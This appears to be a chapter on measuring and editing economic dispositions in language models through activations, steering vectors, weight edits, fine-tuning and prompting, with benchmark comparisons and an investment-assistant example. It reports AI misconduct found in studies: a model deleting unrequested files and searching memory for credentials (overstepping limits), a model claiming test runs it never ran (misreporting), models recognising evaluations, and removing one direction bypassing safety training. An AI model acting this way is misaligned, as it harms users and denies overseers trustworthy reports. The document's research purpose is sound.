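Developers can read the activations of their own closed models, and at least one has published results from trait directions. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes using persona vectors, emotion vectors and sparse autoencoder features to study why early versions of the model sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked it to delete.

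Steering with persona vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Without steering, projections onto such vectors were on average lower before a destructive action than before the model paused to think in a similar situation, which is consistent with the steering results. But these are averages, so they don't show how often a low projection would correctly predict a destructive action.

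The "cautious" vector is the closest of these to an economic preference, but a model that is cautious about deleting files may not be cautious about gambles. Steering towards the "peaceful" and "relaxed" emotion vectors made destructive actions more common, which you wouldn't expect from their names.

In one case Anthropic studied, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords or other credentials it hadn't been given. Both positive and negative steering with a feature for unsafe and risky code reduced this behaviour. With negative steering, the model never considered the search, while with positive steering it recognised the danger and refused. A high reading on such a feature could therefore precede either a dangerous action or a refusal.

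The effects of individual features also often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic found no clear relation between a feature's effect on behaviour and the change in its activity. The same reading may therefore mean different things in two versions of a model, which is a problem for audits that compare them.

Anthropic also used features to search training transcripts for signs of deception, distress and other concerns. It flagged transcripts in the top 1% of a calibration set, had Claude remove uninteresting cases, and gave the most concerning ones to people to review. Some transcripts were flagged only because a model was reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. In an economic audit, a story about a miser could similarly produce a high reading for selfishness. False alarms are manageable in this kind of screening because the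 flags are used only to choose which transcripts to review.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 instead uses a separate network to translate activations into written explanations. A Claude-based investigator then looks for differences between these explanations and what the model wrote. In one example, the model wrote that a new game strategy had won in its test runs, but the explanations indicated that it had never run any. The card also covers character traits such as warmth, but Anthropic scored those from behaviour.

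Neither card's analysis of activations covers preferences about sharing, monetary gambles or delayed payments. The methods could be applied to these preferences, but the published results don't show whether they would work.

### What internal readings add to behavioural tests

On current evidence, behavioural tests are the better starting point. *AuditBench* (2026) tested an AI investigator on models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion. The investigator did best with tools that used only the models' outputs. Tools that read activations raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average in one group of models, and made little difference in another. The hidden behaviours were dispositions, though not economic preferences, and researchers had installed them, so the investigator's answers could be checked.

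Internal readings are most useful when there is reason to doubt that a model's behaviour in tests reflects how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognised an evaluation in 7.6% of the turns in its behavioural audits, mostly without the model mentioning it. A model that recognises a dictator game as a test might give away half the money in the game but much less in a real negotiation. An internal reading could reveal this recognition, but it is also hard to measure. Anthropic's difference-of-means probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the written explanations of the activations.

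Outsiders can't make this kind of check on closed models, which include the most capable ones. But they can have an open-weight model read a closed model's answers and record the open model's activations. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) used a similar method to compare versions of a model, with the original version reading every answer. For a version fine-tuned on human answers, the projection on the "evil" direction rose by 1.5 standard deviations, and the projections on "impolite" and "apathetic" rose by more than 2.

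Blunter writing might account for much of this change, so it doesn't mean that human answers made the model evil. The paper also warns that such named directions are not independent psychological assessments. The method measures the text of the answers rather than the internal state of the model that wrote them, so it can't reveal a disposition that the text conceals.

A blind trial would be a more direct test of whether an audit can read economic preferences. Buchanan and Foster have already trained models to have a chosen level of risk aversion. Researchers could train a larger set this way, add some models with unrelated training, and give auditors the weights without saying which is which. The auditors would rank the models by risk aversion from their activations on neutral prompts, then predict the models' choices in investments, insurance and games. If they did better than auditors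 who had only a short behavioural test, the internal readings would have added information beyond that test.

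## Can a model's dispositions be edited by changing these directions?

An audit might show that an investment assistant is more cautious than its client, or that a bargaining assistant concedes too much. The developer can then change the prompt, steer the model, edit its weights or train it further. Each method can change the model's economic choices, but it is harder to change one disposition by the right amount in every situation without changing anything else.

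### Four ways to make the change

A prompt describes the behaviour the developer wants, such as "you are a risk-averse adviser". Steering adds αv, the direction v scaled by α, to the activations each time the model runs. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model on examples of the behaviour. LoRA, a version of fine-tuning that takes less compute, trains only a small set of added weights.

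Removing a direction from the weights requires no training. Each block writes to the residual stream through a matrix W. To stop it from writing along a direction d of length 1, the developer replaces W with

W' = W − d(dᵀW)

Editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream removes a direction from the model permanently. It applies the same subtraction as removal during a run, but in the weights.

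| Method | Precision | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Depends on wording; small changes can have large effects | As long as the text is in the prompt | A few extra tokens per request |
| Steering | Any strength, until the text becomes incoherent | As long as the code adds the vector | A small set of contrasting examples, and access to activations |
| Removal from the weights | All of the direction, or a fixed fraction of it | Until someone restores the weights | One calculation per matrix, and access to the weights |
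| Fine-tuning | Indirect, through the choice of examples | Until someone retrains the model | Hundreds or thousands of examples, and a new copy for each setting |

Steering vectors take little data and time to build. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) computed them from about 100 pairs of preferred and rejected answers in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*. On maths and coding tests, the steered models did better than versions trained with two standard methods, and took much less time to produce. These tests didn't involve economic preferences.

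Removing a direction is ill-suited to editing preferences. If the projection onto a generosity direction is higher for a poor recipient than for a rich one, removal sets both projections to zero and the model loses that distinction. Adding a constant multiple of the direction, αv, raises both equally and preserves the gap. A developer who wants a permanent shift can build αv into one block's output, which is equivalent to steering the model on every input.

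### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts in two small Gemma-2 models. An AI judge gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. Prompting averaged 0.89, LoRA 0.62, difference-of-means steering 0.24, sparse autoencoder features 0.17 and linear probes 0.10.

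Probes and differences of means were also the best at detecting the concepts, with an AUC of 0.94. A direction can therefore detect a concept very well and still be poor for steering it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underestimated sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled forum posts to choose the features, steering worked almost as well as LoRA but less well than prompting. They kept only the best matches between features and labels, judged partly by an estimate of how well each feature steers. Some features therefore work well, but a developer may not find one for the preference they want to change.

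Steering works better for broad goals than for specific ones. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested goals at three levels of detail, from expressing autonomy in general to using the word "self-authored". On a scale from 0 to 4, difference-of-means steering of Gemma-2-9B averaged 2.76 on the broadest goals and 0.07 on the most specific, while prompting stayed around 3. On broad personality goals, steering did as well as prompting. "Be more generous" is a broad goal, but a specific rule such as "never offer more than 40%" probably belongs in the prompt.

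The most complete comparison is from October 2026. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models. No steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects. These are some of their results for the smaller model, measured as changes on scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance to the instruction | Loss of fluency |
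|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Steering trained to imitate a prompt | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The third method, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), trains a steering module to reproduce a prompt's effect on the activations. It makes the model express the concept most strongly, but the model's answers follow the instruction much less closely.

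Difference of means, the method used to find many of the economic directions, produces a small gain in English and almost equal losses in relevance and fluency. When Yang and colleagues tested it in four other languages, the gain was still 0.31, but the losses rose to 0.61 for relevance and 0.58 for fluency. A developer who tested a steered assistant only in English would miss the larger losses.

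They also averaged eleven side effects into one score, covering areas such as mathematics, knowledge, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). The prompt-imitating method lowered this score by 0.12 in the larger model. An average like this could hide a large loss in safety behaviour if the other changes were small. Such a loss is plausible, because Fan and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a single direction reliably bypassed a model's safety training.

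### Comparisons on economic choices

None of those benchmarks involves economic choices, where the aim of editing is to move a number to a particular value. Fan and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.3-70B choose between 50 tokens for sure and a coin flip for a larger prize. Without intervention, the model switched to the gamble when the prize reached about 125 tokens.

Prompting the model to be "barely" risk-taking had no effect, but "slightly" made it gamble for a prize of 20 to 25 tokens, even though winning would leave it with less than the sure 50. Sparse autoencoder features gave intermediate results, with the model switching to the gamble at prizes of about 65 to 75 tokens. Steering along a linear probe's direction let the researchers set this switching point almost anywhere between 30 and 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2.

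Giving the model worked examples didn't produce this kind of control. The switching point stayed between 97 and 101 no matter how many of the examples had the gamble as the answer. At a prize of 100 the two options have the same expected value, so the examples may have led the model to calculate expected values.

Prompting did much better in the ultimatum game. Worked examples moved the smallest offer the model would accept from about 10 to 40 tokens, and steering with the probe covered 30 to 60. So the advantage of steering depends on which preference is being changed. The error of 2 tokens applies only to the lottery on which the researchers tuned the steering strength.

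Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, the model before fine-tuning cooperated 97% of the time when it moved first, compared with 30% for people, and its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did. Cooperation stayed high when prompts described a selfish or a moral character.

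The researchers then trained two versions of the model on 400 worked solutions each: a selfish one that maximised its own payoff, and a moral one that gave equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would receive if everyone acted as it did. The selfish version stopped cooperating when it moved second. The training also affected tasks outside the games. When two sellers repeatedly set prices and the prompt hinted at collusion, the original model charged close to the monopoly price, the selfish version charged less and the moral version charged least. Scores for jailbreak resistance and social bias improved, and factual accuracy barely changed.

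However, the selfish version often acted against its own interest. In one game, cooperating first pays 45 if the other player cooperates and 10 otherwise, while defecting first pays 90 or 15 in the same cases. Given the model's stated beliefs about the other player, the expected payoff is about 27.5 for cooperating and about 50 for defecting, but the model always cooperated. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too many cases where cooperating first was the best choice. In an ultimatum game, the model rejected every offer of 15, even though rejecting left it with only 10.

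### Ethics training and risk-taking

Training can also change an economic preference by accident. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), presented at the 2026 American Economic Association meeting, studied how training a model to be more ethical affects its risk-taking. Among the 50 models it first tested, those that a safety leaderboard ranked as safer tended to be more cautious, but on two of the tasks the ranking explained only 8 to 9% of the variation in risk-taking.

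They then fine-tuned five models on 178 questions with harmless, helpful or honest answers. Mistral 7B, an old open-weight model with little earlier training of this kind, changed most. The researchers also trained separate versions of it on each virtue:

| Task | Original | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks (0–10) | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
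| Dollars out of 10 placed on a risky bet | 5.65 | 3.62 | 4.71 | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| Choice among six gambles (1 = safest) | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Allocation to stocks over bonds (0–10) | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

The bet loses 67% of the time and otherwise wins 2.5 times the stake, so on average it gains about 15 cents per dollar bet. Training on all three virtues reduced risk-taking in every task, but training on just one sometimes increased it. All four trained versions called themselves risk-averse every time the researchers asked, including the helpful version, which put more into stocks than the original model did.

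Across the five models, a rise of 10 percentage points in correct answers to ethics questions was associated with $0.81 less on the $10 bet. On the other three tasks, scores fell by between 0.26 and 0.51 points. The researchers summarise this as a 2 to 8% fall in risk appetite. Each regression uses more than 2,000 answers, but they come from only five models, so the estimates are much less certain than they would be if the answers were independent. A control version trained on ordinary questions would help separate the effect of the ethics content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

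Ouyang and colleagues also report that the caution persists despite prompting. When told to be risk-loving, the original Mistral bet more than $8, while the version trained on all three virtues bet nothing. But that version also bet nothing when told to be risk-neutral or risk-averse, and it always chose the second-safest of the six gambles, so it may have stopped responding to instructions rather than become deeply cautious. Its accuracy on a sentiment test also fell from 70% to 17%, which suggests that the training damaged it. The version trained only on harmlessness still followed instructions, betting $9.00, $4.39 and $0.10 under the three prompts.

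The researchers then used Mistral to forecast companies' investment from their earnings calls, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average forecast fell from 0.124 to 0.001 after training on all three virtues. The researchers conclude that moderate ethics training improves the forecasts but too much ruins them. The evidence for an improvement is weak, because the regressions explained the same share of the variation in later investment, 87.3%, whichever version of the model made the forecasts.

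### An investment assistant

Suppose a client asks an assistant how to divide $100,000 between stocks and bonds. If the client cares only about average return and variance, and bonds are treated as safe, the best share in stocks is

share = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

where μ is the expected return on stocks, σ their standard deviation, r the return on bonds and γ the client's risk aversion. The stocks-and-bonds prompt in Ouyang and colleagues' study gives μ as 9.08%, σ as 17.93% and r as 4.25%. For a client with a γ of 3, the share is 0.0483/(3 × 0.0321), or about 50%.

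The original Mistral's average answer was equivalent to putting 58% in stocks, which would be about $8,000 too much for this client. The version trained on all three virtues averaged 35%, which would be about $15,000 too little.

A developer could adjust the steering strength until the average recommendation was right, but the average can be right while most of the recommendations are wrong. In this invented example, the expected returns stay the same and only the riskiness of stocks changes:

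| Standard deviation of stocks | Right share for the client | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 82% | 62% | 53% |
| 18% | 50% | 30% | 53% |
| 25% | 26% | 6% | 53% |
| Average | 53% | 33% | 53% |

Before the edit, the assistant is always 20 points too cautious. Afterwards, its average recommendation is exactly right, but its recommendations no longer depend on risk and are off by 29, 3 and 27 points. The typical error is still about 20 points, and in the riskiest market the client holds twice as much stock as they should. Real edits can hide changes in this way, as happened when Park and colleagues set DeepSeek's investment bias to neutral.

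The developer should first estimate the client's γ from several choices, including some with losses, because a label like "moderate" could mean many things. The following measurements are then needed both before and after the edit:

1. The recommended share at different levels of risk, return and wealth, compared with the right share in each case, under several wordings and both orders of the options.
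2. The assistant's forecasts of returns, to check that the edit hasn't changed its optimism.
3. Choices with a clear right answer, such as two equally risky funds with different expected returns.
4. The response to a second client with a γ of 6, whose share in stocks should be half as large.
5. Patience, generosity, honesty about risks and refusal to help with fraud.
6. Fluency and accuracy in every language the clients use.

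The developer should run the same tests on an unedited model prompted with the client's risk tolerance. The developer could also have ordinary software calculate the share and use the model only to explain it, which avoids editing the model's disposition.

### Whose preferences should an assistant have?

One view is that an assistant should adopt its user's preferences. This view is most convincing for investment advice, where the client bears the risk. Ouyang and colleagues argue that a taste for risk, unlike a bias, is neither right nor wrong, so an adviser has no error to correct. A developer who makes one model more cautious for everyone overrides the preferences of clients who want to take more risk.

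Others would prefer a common norm of fairness, because an assistant's choices also affect people who aren't its users. In a negotiation, one side's gain is often the other side's loss. It also matters whom an assistant is fair to, as Lu and colleagues' pricing experiment shows. GPT-4o was very cooperative in the games, but when the prompt hinted at collusion it charged the highest prices, which helps sellers at their customers' expense. But people disagree about what is fair, and someone who hires a negotiator expects the negotiator to take their side.

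A third possibility is for the assistant to stay neutral, setting out the options without adding a preference of its own. This makes sense when the user's preferences are unknown and there is time to ask. But an agent that has to act can't always abstain, and it's often unclear which action would be neutral. For example, a risk-neutral investor has a γ of zero, and under the formula, the amount to borrow and invest in stocks keeps growing as γ approaches zero. In a dictator game, neither giving nothing nor giving half is obviously neutral.

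Whichever view a developer takes, someone else can use the same direction to steer the model the opposite way. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, for example, adding a vector raised trust-game investment, and reversing its sign cut investment to almost nothing. A company could demonstrate a generous bargaining assistant in public and use a selfish one with customers. Anyone with the technical skill can make such edits to an open-weight model.

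Restricting access to steering wouldn't stop people from making a model selfish, because Lu and colleagues did this to GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with only 400 examples. A regulator couldn't detect steering or fine-tuning by reading the prompt, and would have to test the offers the deployed assistant makes.
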